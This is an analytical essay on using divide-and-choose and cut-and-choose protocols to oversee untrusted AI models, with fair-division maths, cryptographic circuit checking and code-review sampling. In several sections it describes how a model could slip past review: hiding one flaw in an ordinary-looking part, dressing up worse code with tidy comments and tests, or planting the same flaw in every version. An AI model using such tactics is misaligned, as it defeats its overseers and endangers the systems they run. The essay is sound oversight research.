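# Divide-and-choose protocols for overseeing untrusted AI models

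## The two protocols and the problem of the weaker overseer

Divide-and-choose lets two parties share something without a referee. One party splits it into two pieces, and the other takes whichever piece it prefers. Children use this method to share cake. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea applies a version of it to seabed mining. A developed state that wants a mining permit must propose two areas of roughly equal value, and a UN authority picks one to reserve for developing countries. In cut-and-choose, a technique from cryptography, one party prepares many items that should all follow an agreed recipe, and the other opens a random few to check whether they do.

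Each arrangement gives a party some protection against a counterpart it does not trust. People who rely on capable AI models could use such protection, because they increasingly have to accept work they cannot check in full. With AI, the model would be the proposer, which splits the task or prepares the items. The chooser, which picks a piece or picks what to check, would be the overseer or something acting on its behalf. The overseer is a person or weaker model that must judge work it could not have done itself. It is unclear whether either arrangement would still protect the overseer.

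### A hundred parts and time for ten

Suppose a model delivers a large change to a company's software in 100 parts, and the reviewer who must accept or reject the whole change has time to read only ten. The model may have done the whole job well. It may also have cut corners in thirty parts, or hidden something harmful in one, because it is pursuing aims other than its overseer's. A capable model is untrusted if nobody can rule this out. The model also made the partition, deciding where each part begins and ends.

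The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation is now common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of code changes that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and the remaining human review was increasingly approval without comment. Developers did not reverse changes more often than before. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental bugs, but it is weak evidence about deliberate ones, because developers won't reverse a change over a flaw they haven't noticed.

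Handing the reading to another AI may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined a survey of developers with interviews and found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a large volume of reviews, though its correlations cannot establish causation. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before models write code that experts cannot understand. They cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it.

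A reviewer may lack the time or the skill to check a model's work. In the code example, the reviewer lacks time but could judge any one part by reading it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the reviewers lack skill. People with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a model that has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, and they are not allowed to consult a doctor or the literature. They cannot tell whether an answer is right by reading it closely. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues define as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Sampling reduces how much a reviewer has to read, but by itself it does not help a reviewer who lacks the skill to judge what they read.

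### Half, by one's own valuation

The cake procedure has an exact guarantee, and the proof takes a few lines. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives each party a utility function $u$, which assigns a value to every piece of the cake and the value 1 to the whole. The proposer cuts the cake into pieces $X$ and $Y$ that it considers equal, so that

$$u_P(X) = u_P(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

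The proposer keeps a piece it values at one half, whichever piece the chooser takes. The chooser's values also sum to 1, $u_C(X) + u_C(Y) = 1$, so it values at least one piece at a half or more, and it takes that piece. Each party can therefore secure at least half by its own valuation, whatever the other does, without knowing the other's preferences or trusting what it says.

The outcome need not be equal. A proposer who plays safe gets exactly half, as Endriss notes, and the chooser usually gets more. Say the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the proposer likes both flavours equally, and the chooser likes only chocolate. A cut along the line between the flavours leaves the proposer with half of what it values and the chooser with everything it values. (A proposer who knows the chooser's tastes can also cut to exploit them.)

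In *Self-Enforcing Protocols*, the security writer Schneier values divide-and-choose because it needs no trusted third party to inspect the cut or settle complaints. Under its rules, the proposer gains nothing from a cut that the chooser will find lopsided. Schneier also concedes that one party can still punch the other and run off with the whole cake. The guarantee holds only among parties who follow the rules, which is a real limitation when the proposer is an untrusted model with access to a company's systems.

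The proof rests on assumptions that cake satisfies easily and software may not.

- Values add up, so that two pieces together are worth the sum of their separate values. Half a program may be worth nothing.
- The proposer can find a cut that it considers even. Endriss secures this by assuming that value varies continuously along the cake.
- Each party can value the pieces. The guarantee is a half *by the chooser's own valuation*, and a chooser who cannot tell good code from bad gets half of something it has misjudged.
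- Both parties want the good. The procedure also works for chores, which both parties want to avoid, but they do have to care about the same thing in the same direction. It is unclear what the overseer could leave over that a model would want.

The third assumption, that the overseer can value the pieces reliably, causes most of the difficulty. An overseer that could do this would already have much less of an oversight problem.

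### Bad items, if there are enough of them

Endriss and Schneier both call the cake procedure "cut-and-choose", but cryptographers also use that term for a different protocol. In the encyclopedia entry *Cut-and-Choose Protocol*, Crépeau (2011) defines it as a protocol in which one party tries to convince another that it constructed some data honestly, by a method they had agreed on. Crépeau traces the first instance to Michael Rabin, who used it in 1977 to convince one party that a number it had received was the product of two primes of a particular form.

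In a textbook example, a bank agrees to sign a cheque without seeing it, to protect the customer's privacy. The customer prepares 100 sealed envelopes, each of which should contain a cheque for the same small sum. The bank picks 99 of them at random and opens them. If all 99 are in order, it signs the last one through the envelope. A customer who slipped in one cheque for a million has a one in a hundred chance of getting it signed, because the bank must leave that envelope shut.

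The customer must seal the envelopes before the bank picks, and the bank must pick at random. Sealing the envelopes fixes their contents, which makes them what cryptographers call a commitment. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a scheme for checking that a language model's computation ran as claimed, shows why the choice must be random. If a cheating prover can predict which layers of the network will be audited, it can put its deviation in a layer that nobody will examine. The scheme therefore effectively uses cut-and-choose. The prover first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the computation, and the verifier then draws the layers at random.

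The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how many items are bad. In the code example, a reviewer who reads ten parts at random will miss a single bad part 90% of the time, but if thirty parts are bad, the chance of missing all of them is less than 3%. The bank does much better because its envelopes are interchangeable copies and it needs only one, so it can open the other 99. The reviewer needs all 100 parts of the change, including the 90 that nobody has read.

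In divide-and-choose, the chooser takes the share it prefers, and the proposer divides fairly because it gets what is left. In cut-and-choose, the chooser picks which items to open at random, so it doesn't need to guess where the problems are, but it must be able to recognise a problem in an open item. This protocol deters the proposer from making bad items only if the proposer wants to avoid being caught. Otherwise, the check still catches some bad items but doesn't discourage the proposer from making them.

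If a model can predict which parts of its work will look suspicious, a reviewer who mixes the protocols by reading the ten most suspicious parts loses the guarantee of the random draw, because the model can hide the flaw in a part that looks ordinary. Choosing parts this way is often sensible when reviewing the work of human colleagues.

### Training signal or final check

Whether a given chance of detection is good enough depends on how the verdict is used. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish a training method, which should make honesty the model's best policy, from a mechanism that catches a model when it states something false or does something bad. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe training a model to write long legal contracts, which requires someone to grade each draft. Paying a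 person to read a whole contract for each grade would be far too expensive. The 100-part code change, by contrast, is finished work that will run on the company's machines tomorrow.

An example from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues shows how much these uses can differ. They imagine a judge that believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying model with probability 0.6. They measure the incentive to tell the truth as the difference of the logarithms, $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$. This is positive, so training on the judge's verdicts gives a model an incentive to become more truthful. But if the judge decided which code to ship, and accepted work with the same probabilities, most lies would get through. Training can tolerate noisy verdicts because errors average out over many thousands of grades, whereas a single harmful part that passes a final check may be enough to cause damage.

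Cryptographers judge a check by two standards. *Completeness* means that honest work passes. *Soundness* means that false work fails, except with small probability, whatever strategy the cheat uses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies both standards to protocols in which a weak verifier questions a powerful AI model. Suppose the reviewer of the code change reads ten random parts and approves the change if all ten are fine. This rule is complete as long as the reviewer never objects to good code. Its soundness is respectable if thirty parts are bad, but very poor if only one is.

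Human reviewers sometimes object to good code. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes such mistakes in its theory. In its protocol, a person questions a model's claim one detail at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each additional check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, so more checking is not always better, even with unlimited time. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of good parts, independently each time, a flawless change passes ten checks with probability $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$ and checks of all 100 parts with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$.

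### Where the structure appears in AI oversight

Few proposals for overseeing AI use either protocol's name. One that does is *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, a March 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala. It treats AI developers as the cutters, who disclose their systems' risks and suggest how to test them, and regulators as the choosers, who may impose the most revealing of those tests. However, the untrusted party in this proposal is a company, which is an easier case than an untrusted model.

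Many protocols have this structure without using these names. Crépeau counts interactive proofs among the important examples of cut-and-choose. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks it questions, typically chosen with some randomness, before accepting or rejecting the claim. Chen and colleagues adapt these proofs to AI by making the model the prover and counting how often the verifier has to consult a human.

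AI debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, also has a proposer and a chooser. In the recursive form that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes, one model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each of them. Its opponent selects the subquestion where it expects to win, rather than choosing at random or by taste, and the procedure repeats on that subquestion.

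Most of the support for these schemes comes from theorems and laboratory experiments. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Researchers disagree about who should propose and who should choose, and they hold five main positions.

1. The right to choose is enough to discipline the proposer, because a model that must live with the overseer's pick does best by dividing fairly.
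2. A random sample can police work that the model has already committed to, provided that exposure costs the model more than cheating gains it.
3. An overseer can verify a single untrusted model by spot checks alone, so long as a few wrong answers cannot change the final result.
4. A rival model of similar ability should choose what to challenge, because the overseer does not know where to look.
5. The proposer should choose which part comes under scrutiny, after a rival has put odds on every part, so that a rival unable to find the flaw can still register doubt.

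## The view that the right to choose makes the proposer divide fairly

An overseer who uses divide-and-choose does not need to know how or why the model made its cut. The overseer only needs to compare the two pieces, because the model's self-interest makes it divide fairly without anyone inspecting the cut. This could help a weak overseer, since judging which of two finished things is better is often easier than making either one or finding its faults.

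Business lawyers rely on the same reasoning. Many partnership agreements contain a buy-sell, or shotgun, clause, under which one partner names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) quotes the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that the possibility of ending up on either side of the deal "keeps the first mover honest".

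Marwala's proposal for AI regulation, in the United Nations University article, also relies on this view. Developers would propose safety thresholds and tests, and regulators would choose the strictest. Marwala argues that developers would do best to disclose risks honestly, because playing down a risk would make tighter oversight more likely. Regulators would not have to monitor companies constantly.

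Unlike a child who cuts a cake, the developer in this proposal isn't left with whatever the other side doesn't choose. A child who cuts unevenly gets the smaller slice, but a developer who suggests three easy tests only has to pass the hardest of them. Regulators could deter this by imposing their own tests or finding the risks the developer left out, but both take expertise that regulators lacked to begin with. Regulators would also have some leverage over a company, because companies want market access, customers and a good reputation, and a regulator can withhold at least the first. Overseers may not have similar leverage over an untrusted model, because nobody can be sure what it wants.

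### What a proposer gains by knowing the chooser

A proposer who cuts the cake into two pieces it values equally is guaranteed half, but one who knows the chooser's preferences can sometimes get more. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong give an example in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*. The proposer values all parts of the cake equally and knows that the chooser cares only about the leftmost quarter. A cut down the middle would give the proposer half, but if it cuts off the leftmost quarter, the chooser takes that piece and the proposer keeps three quarters. If the chooser values every part of that quarter equally, the proposer can keep even more by cutting just past one eighth of the way along. The left piece then contains slightly more than half of what the chooser wants, so the chooser takes it and the proposer keeps almost seven eighths.

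The guarantee still holds, because the chooser gets at least half by its own valuation. But a chooser who has received a fair share can't conclude that the proposer divided fairly. A reviewer who judges code by its speed and readability, because those are the qualities they know how to judge, is like the chooser who wants only the leftmost quarter. The model can make the code fast and readable and choose everything else about it freely.

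In *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022) work out how a self-interested proposer should divide several goods. A proposer that knows the chooser's values ranks the goods by the ratio of its own value to the chooser's. It puts just enough low-ratio goods in one pile to make the chooser take that pile, and it keeps the rest. Proposing is then far better than choosing.

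A proposer who is unsure of the chooser's values should hedge. In one example, the proposer prefers the filling of a cake and suspects that the chooser values the icing and cherry highly. The pile the proposer hopes to keep might contain all of the filling, 59% of the icing and 31% of the cherry. Splitting the icing and cherry between the piles makes the chooser's valuation less variable, so the chooser is less likely to take the pile the proposer wants.

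Under fairly mild assumptions, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that the chooser does better when there are few goods and the proposer does better when there are many. A likely reason is that a proposer dividing two or three goods can easily misjudge which pile the chooser will prefer, but with a hundred goods its misjudgements about individual goods mostly cancel, so it can predict the choice quite well. This suggests that the reviewer of the 100-part code change is at a disadvantage, at least if the reviewer's opinions of the different parts are roughly independent, as their model requires.

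A better procedure would not fully solve this. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that no deterministic mechanism based on the parties' reported values can both guarantee each a proportional share and make honest reporting always the best strategy, even with only two parties. Divide-and-choose has a weaker property they call "risk-averse truthful", which means that misstating one's preferences either brings no gain or carries some risk of a loss. So a cautious proposer who knows nothing about the chooser will cut evenly, but one who knows more or minds risk less may not.

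### Learning the chooser's tastes

A proposer can also start out not knowing the chooser's preferences and learn them from what the chooser picks. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the proposer cuts a new, identical cake once each round and the chooser takes the left or right piece.

If the chooser always takes the piece it prefers, the proposer can use binary search to find the chooser's midpoint, where the two pieces are worth the same to the chooser. The proposer first cuts the cake in the middle. If the chooser takes the left piece, the midpoint is left of the cut, so the proposer next cuts a quarter of the way along. Each round halves the stretch where the midpoint can be, so ten rounds locate it to within a thousandth of the cake. From then on, the proposer cuts right beside the midpoint,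 on whichever side leaves the proposer the piece it likes better.

Brânzei and colleagues measure the cost of this learning as regret,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u^{*}-u_t\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the proposer's share in round $t$ and $u^{*}$ is the share it would get if it had known the midpoint all along. After about $\log_2 T$ rounds, the proposer's error is about $1/T$, and the small losses in the remaining rounds add up to no more than a constant. Total regret is therefore of order $\log T$. In a game of a million rounds, the proposer would need only about 20 to learn what it needs.

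The chooser can protect itself by sometimes taking the piece it likes less, which hides its preferences. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a chooser who sees each cut before picking has a deterministic strategy that works against any proposer. It keeps the chooser's average share above $1/2 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ and the proposer's to at most $1/2$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the chooser must pick before seeing the cut, a coin toss between left and right gives each party half in expectation.

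This defence reduces the proposer's share to a half without raising the chooser's above a half. The predictable chooser was already getting about half by its own valuation in almost every round. The defence is probably worth the trouble if what the proposer was taking beyond its half was something the overseer should have cared about but didn't know to look for.

A chooser that only occasionally takes the piece it likes less won't be protected for long. If its total sacrifice from doing so over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, a proposer who knows $\alpha$ can keep its regret to about $T^{(\alpha+1)/2}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For $\alpha = 1/2$ this is $T^{3/4}$, so the average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. The chooser has to keep its preferences hard to infer throughout the game, which means regularly accepting the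 piece it likes less.

These results cover only one cut per round, but a model that splits up a software project has far more freedom. In *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, Brânzei and Phillips (2026) let the proposer make several cuts and group the resulting intervals into two pieces, which increases the amount it can take. For example, if the proposer values the ends of the cake and the chooser values the centre, two cuts let the proposer offer the centre and keep both ends, which one cut can't do.

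But the proposer learns much more slowly when it can make two or more cuts. For any fixed number of these, regret against a chooser who always takes its favourite piece grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If the proposer can divide the cake in any way, then for any deterministic strategy there is some chooser against whom regret is at least of order $T/(\log T)^2$. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, regret rises from about 20 rounds' worth with one cut to 1,000 with several cuts and 5,000 with arbitrary divisions. This is somewhat reassuring, since the proposer learns little from a single pick between two complicated pieces about why the chooser preferred one of them.

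People do try this sort of exploitation, though not very well. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018), 131 people divided cakes with automated partners that always acted on their true preferences. Each person divided the same cake seven times under each procedure and saw the partners' preferences only in the last two rounds. When the person cut and the partner chose, the researchers found evidence that people learned their partner's preferences and used them. But across the procedures, about 80% of people made at least one move that was bound to hurt them. For example, some saw the partner take the right-hand piece and then made their next cut further left, which gave them an even smaller piece.

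A capable model would probably not make this mistake. It may not need many rounds either, because training on human writing and ratings could already allow it to predict much of what reviewers like.

### A chooser who often picks the worse piece

So far the chooser has always known which piece it prefers. An overseer who can't judge the work may not. Suppose that two pieces are worth $x$ and $1-x$ to both parties, with $x$ at least one half, and that the chooser picks the better piece with probability $q$. The proposer gets the worse piece when the chooser is right and the better one when the chooser is wrong, so its expected share is

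$$q(1-x)+(1-q)x=\tfrac{1}{2}+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-q\right)(2x-1).$$

The second form shows when an uneven cut benefits the proposer. If $q$ is above one half, the last term is negative for any uneven cut, so the proposer does best with $x = 1/2$. If $q$ is below one half, the proposer gains more as the cut becomes more uneven. For a cut with $x = 0.9$, the shares are as follows.

| Chance that the chooser picks the better piece | Proposer's expected share | Chooser's expected share |
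|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

This is encouraging in one way, because the overseer only has to judge better than chance to give the proposer a reason to cut evenly. When the chooser is right 60% of the time, the lopsided cut earns the proposer 0.42 and an even one earns 0.50.

However, $q$ depends on how the pieces look as well as on the chooser, and the proposer made the pieces. A model could give the worse half of a program tidy comments and a long list of passing tests, and leave the better half looking rough. If this lowers $q$ to 0.3, the lopsided cut earns the proposer 0.66. If the disguise only works some of the time, and $q$ stays at 0.6 when it fails, the lopsided cut still beats the even one as long as the disguise works more than one time in three.

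An ignorant chooser is wrong more often than chance only if it has opinions that the proposer can predict and exploit, like a reviewer's trust in tidy code. An overseer who fears this could use a more capable chooser, such as a rival model, or toss a coin.

The coin restores the chooser's half on average, whatever the proposer does, but it also removes the proposer's reason to cut evenly. At $q = 1/2$, the formula gives the proposer one half for every value of $x$, so the proposer loses nothing by cutting 0.9/0.1. The chooser then gets nine tenths or one tenth with equal probability. This may be acceptable over thousands of small tasks, but it is a poor way to decide which half of a program will run a hospital. If the chooser uses its own judgement some of the time and the coin otherwise, $q$ moves closer to one half. This limits the chooser's loss when it has been fooled, but it also weakens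 the proposer's incentive to cut evenly when the chooser's judgement is sound.

### Partners who must buy or sell

The same problem arises in business partnerships with buy-sell clauses, where one partner (the proposer) names a price and the other (the chooser) decides whether to buy or sell at that price. The company is usually worth about the same to both partners, but one may know its value far better than the other, just as a model may know the quality of its own code far better than a reviewer does.

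Brooks and colleagues model a partnership that has broken down, so that the company is worth more under one owner than under two. Only one partner knows its value. Suppose that the partners have equal stakes, that the company is worth $V$ to a sole owner, and that the informed partner has to name a price $p$ for half of it. In one equilibrium, it names the fair price, $V/2$, and the uninformed partner tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. The informed partner's expected payoff is

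$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V-p)=\tfrac{V}{2},$$

and $p$ cancels out. The informed partner is willing to name the fair price, but it would do equally well with any other. Here too, the coin protects the chooser on average without giving the proposer a reason to be honest. Brooks and colleagues point out that there are also equilibria in which the informed partner names the same price whatever the company is worth.

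The incentive to divide fairly is stronger if the chooser knows which values are possible. In *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, Landeo and Spier (2013) consider a company worth either 250 or 500 to a sole owner, so the fair price for half is 125 or 250. The informed partner names a price, and the uninformed partner buys at 125 and sells at 250. If the company is worth 500 and the informed partner names 125, the other buys, and the informed partner gets 125 instead of 250. If the company is worth 250 and the informed partner names 250, the other sells, and the informed partner nets nothing instead of 125.

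Landeo and Spier tested this with 62 students, who played for cash. The company was worth 250 three times as often as it was worth 500, and everybody knew these odds. When it was worth 500, the pairs split it equally in 40% of cases if the informed partner had to name the price, but in only 7% if the uninformed partner did. Uninformed partners averaged 139 of the 500 when they named the price and 258 when they chose. When the company was worth 250, uninformed choosers averaged 137, so in both cases they got more than half.

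This is the best evidence for the view that the right to choose is enough, and the roles match those in AI oversight, where the better-informed party also proposes. The students had some advantages over a code reviewer, though. They faced a single price from a list of six, they knew the only two values the company could have, and the proposer could not make a bad offer look good.

Landeo and Spier also consider partners who both know the company's value but are not equally good at running it. Suppose the company is worth \$500 million to the more capable partner and \$400 million to the other. If the more capable partner proposes, it can name a price of \$201 million. The other partner would make only \$199 million by buying, so it sells, and the more capable partner keeps \$299 million. If the less capable partner proposes instead, the more capable partner gets \$251 million and the less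 capable one gets \$249 million.

So the proposer should be the partner who is better informed, and also the one who is less capable. These recommendations conflict when one partner is both better informed and more capable, as an untrusted model is likely to be compared with its overseer. Landeo and Spier acknowledge this conflict and suggest that partners in such a position may need a different mechanism. The right to choose is worth less to an overseer who can't do much with a piece of work without the model's help, and less still if the overseer lacks the resources to take one of the options. In another of Landeo and Spier's examples, a rich partner names a price of \$10 million for a \$250 million stake because the other partner can't raise the money to buy.

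Partners also tend to avoid the procedure when they can. In the model of Brooks and colleagues, an uninformed partner never volunteers to name a buy-sell price. An informed partner does so only when the company's value is in a middle range and the gain from ending the partnership is small. In all other cases, either partner does better with an ordinary offer to buy or sell. In a survey of real-estate investment trusts, all 33 respondents had buy-sell clauses in their agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. This could mean only that the partners seldom fell out.

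One of their cases is hard to explain that way. The brewers Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned a Russian beer business under an agreement with a buy-sell clause. When Carlsberg wanted the whole business, it joined with Heineken to take over Scottish & Newcastle instead of triggering the clause, which would in effect have forced it to offer a fair price.

A second experiment, reported in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013), compared a game in which the informed partner had to name a price with one in which either partner could name a price but neither had to. In the second game, the uninformed partner's average payoff was 389 instead of 453, and 24% of pairs stayed deadlocked because nobody made an offer. An overseer would therefore have to make the procedure compulsory and prevent the model from getting what it wants in some other way.

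### What the leftover would have to be worth to a model

The students and the brewers wanted money, so they cared about what the other side left them, but not every proposer does. Landeo and Spier describe a Wisconsin case, *Decker v. Decker*, in which two brothers owned a property company. Frederick wanted to dissolve it and David wanted to keep it going. Frederick used the buy-sell clause to name a price almost three times the value of David's stake. David agreed to sell, but Frederick then refused to buy. The trial court eventually ordered Frederick to sell to David at fair market value, and remarked that Frederick seemed to want to cause his brother further harm. The clause alone couldn't produce a fair outcome because Frederick didn't want the property and wouldn't keep to the rules.

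The leftover can influence a model only if the model gains something from it, and gains more when the leftover is better by the overseer's standards. A model would not obviously gain anything from the half of a program that its overseer turned down. The overseer could instead treat the work as a chore, asking the model to split a job in two and then telling it which half to do. A model that disliked effort would split the job evenly, but there is no particular reason to expect a model to dislike effort.

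Developers could give the model a stake by rewarding it in training according to the value of the leftover piece. Someone would then have to value that piece, and an overseer who can do so reliably could grade the work directly. Rewarding the model whenever the overseer can't tell which piece is better would be easier, because the overseer only has to compare them. But the model could earn the same reward with two equally bad pieces because, unlike someone cutting an existing cake, a model that writes the code decides how good both pieces are.

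Some models might want things that an overseer can divide, such as computing time. A model that wanted as much computing time as possible would have a good reason to split it evenly. But the overseer would then give half to a model it doesn't trust, and would learn nothing about the quality of the model's work.

The hardest case is a model that cares about the piece the overseer keeps. Suppose the model wants to get a hidden flaw into software that the company will run. The leftover is worthless to the model because nobody will run it. Unless the model fears a penalty for being caught, it will put the flaw in one piece and make that piece more attractive, so that an overseer who picks the better-looking piece gets the flaw. Or it can put the flaw in both pieces, so that the overseer's choice doesn't matter.

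## The view that a random sample can police committed work

If a model hides a flaw in both halves of a program, an overseer who only picks the better-looking half can't avoid it. The overseer might catch the flaw by using cut-and-choose, which means reading randomly chosen parts, and wouldn't have to leave the model a reward. Cryptographers use this technique to deter cheating by a party whose work they can't inspect while using it.

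### Opening some circuits and running the rest

The technique is most common in secure two-party computation, where two parties want to compute something from their private data without revealing it to each other. For example, two hospitals might want to know how many patients they share. In a method devised by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the proposer writes the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates and scrambles it. The chooser then runs the scrambled circuit on both parties' encoded data and sees only the final answer.

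The scrambling also hides what the circuit computes, so a dishonest proposer could send a different circuit from the agreed one. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) point out in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* that the output of such a circuit could reveal the chooser's entire input. Cut-and-choose deals with this in four steps.

1. The proposer makes many scrambled versions of the agreed circuit, each with fresh random numbers, and sends them to the chooser.
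2. The chooser picks some of them at random and asks the proposer to open them, which means revealing the random numbers behind them.
3. The chooser checks that each opened circuit is a correct scrambling of the agreed one. If any is not, the proposer has cheated and the chooser stops.
4. If they are all correct, the chooser throws them away, because their secrets are out, and runs the others on the real data.

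The chooser therefore never inspects the circuits it uses. Its confidence in them comes entirely from the circuits it opened, much as a reviewer who has read 10 of the 100 parts of a code change has to judge the other 90 from those 10.

### The chance that every bad item escapes

Suppose the proposer prepares $n$ items, of which $b$ are bad, and the chooser opens $k$ at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ equally likely sets that the chooser could open, and $\binom{n-b}{k}$ of them contain only good items. The chance that the chooser finds nothing wrong is therefore

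$$P(\text{miss})=\binom{n-b}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With a single bad item, this reduces to $1-k/n$, or 90% for the reviewer who opens ten of 100 parts. With ten bad parts, the formula gives

$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{91}\approx 0.33.$$

The last column of this table gives the number of parts the reviewer must open to have at least a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

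| Bad parts among 100 | Chance that ten random parts miss them all | Parts to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95 |
| 2 | 81% | 78 |
| 5 | 58% | 45 |
| 10 | 33% | 25 |
| 30 | 2% | 9 |

The proposer controls how many items are bad, so the row that applies depends on its goal. Cutting corners in one part saves a model little effort, and if it cuts corners in thirty, checking ten parts at random will almost certainly expose it. Random sampling is therefore a good defence against widespread shoddy work, but a model trying to get into the company's systems may need only one bad part, and sampling is a weak defence against that kind of sabotage.

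This difference grows with the size of the job. If a fixed share of the items is bad, the sample doesn't have to grow with the job, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) can propose auditing an AI service that handles billions of requests by checking a few thousand. If the number of bad items is fixed instead, the sample has to grow in proportion to the job. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concludes that spot checks are impractical when only a few of the about 27 million blocks in a compressed language model have been tampered with.

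### What to do with the unopened circuits

After the check, the chooser still has unopened circuits, and a few of them may be bad. If it runs them and they give different answers, it knows that the proposer cheated, but stopping at that point can reveal the chooser's data. Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, describes a proposer who slips in one circuit that outputs garbage only if the first bit of the chooser's input is 0. If the chooser stops, the proposer learns that the bit is 0. The chooser therefore has to carry on as if it hadn't noticed anything, and it needs a way to get the right answer even if some of the circuits are bad.

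The older solution is to take the majority answer from the unopened circuits. To corrupt it, the proposer needs at least half of the unopened circuits to be bad and none of the opened ones. If the chooser opens 64 of 128 circuits, the proposer must make at least 32 bad ones, and the chance that the chooser opens none of them is at most $\binom{96}{64}/\binom{128}{64}$, or about one in a trillion. Many implementations are designed for this level of security, which cryptographers write as $2^{-40}$. Opening about 60% of the circuits instead of half reduces the number needed for this security from 128 to 125.

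Lindell's protocol needs only 40 circuits to limit a cheating proposer's chance of success to $2^{-40}$, because one good unopened circuit is enough for the chooser to get the right answer. The chooser tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it or run it. If two of the circuits it runs give different outputs, the chooser obtains a cryptographic proof that the proposer cheated. In a second, much smaller secure computation, it can exchange this proof for the proposer's private input and then compute the right answer. The proposer can't tell whether this has happened, so it learns nothing about the chooser's data. Cheating succeeds only if all the opened circuits are good and all the others are bad, which requires the proposer to guess every toss.

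Protocols for the cryptocurrency Bitcoin now use the same principle. In *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026), the chooser leaves a fixed number $M$ of $N$ circuits unopened, so a cheating proposer has to make exactly $M$ bad circuits and hope that the chooser leaves those unopened. The chance of this is $1/\binom{N}{M}$. To get it below $2^{-40}$, the proposer has to make 78 circuits if ten stay unopened, 181 if seven do, 2,268 if four do and 18,756 if three do. A chooser who wants to run only three or four circuits must therefore open thousands.

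Batching reduces the number of circuits per run even further if the parties want to run the same computation many times. In an example from Evans and colleagues, the parties plan 1,024 runs and the proposer makes 5,593 circuits. The chooser opens 473 of them and randomly assigns the other 5,120 to 1,024 buckets of five, one bucket for each run. A run goes wrong only if all five of its circuits are bad. Five bad circuits are very unlikely to land in the same bucket unless the proposer makes many, in which case the chooser will almost certainly catch it. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that $2^{-40}$ security for 1,000 runs takes fewer than eight circuits per run.

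According to the survey *SoK* (2025), circuits protected by cut-and-choose still require substantially more resources than circuits for parties who can be trusted to follow the rules.

### Different parts can't vouch for one another

All of these figures depend on the unopened items being interchangeable, like the bank's envelopes, but the parts of a code change do different jobs. If part 17 handles payments and part 18 handles logins, their results can't be put to a majority vote, and a good part doesn't make up for a bad one. So for the code review, none of these schemes improves on the basic formula.

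Asking the model to write every part five times would be wasteful. Cryptographers rely on unopened copies only because opening a circuit makes it useless, whereas reading code does it no harm. A reviewer who has read one version of part 17 and found it sound can use that version and doesn't need the other four.

Extra versions might help with the parts nobody reads, because a computer could compare how the five versions behave and flag any differences. A model could evade this check by putting the same flaw in all five versions of one part. Five of the 500 pieces would then be bad, and a reviewer who still had time to read only ten would miss all five about 90% of the time, which is no better than without the extra versions.

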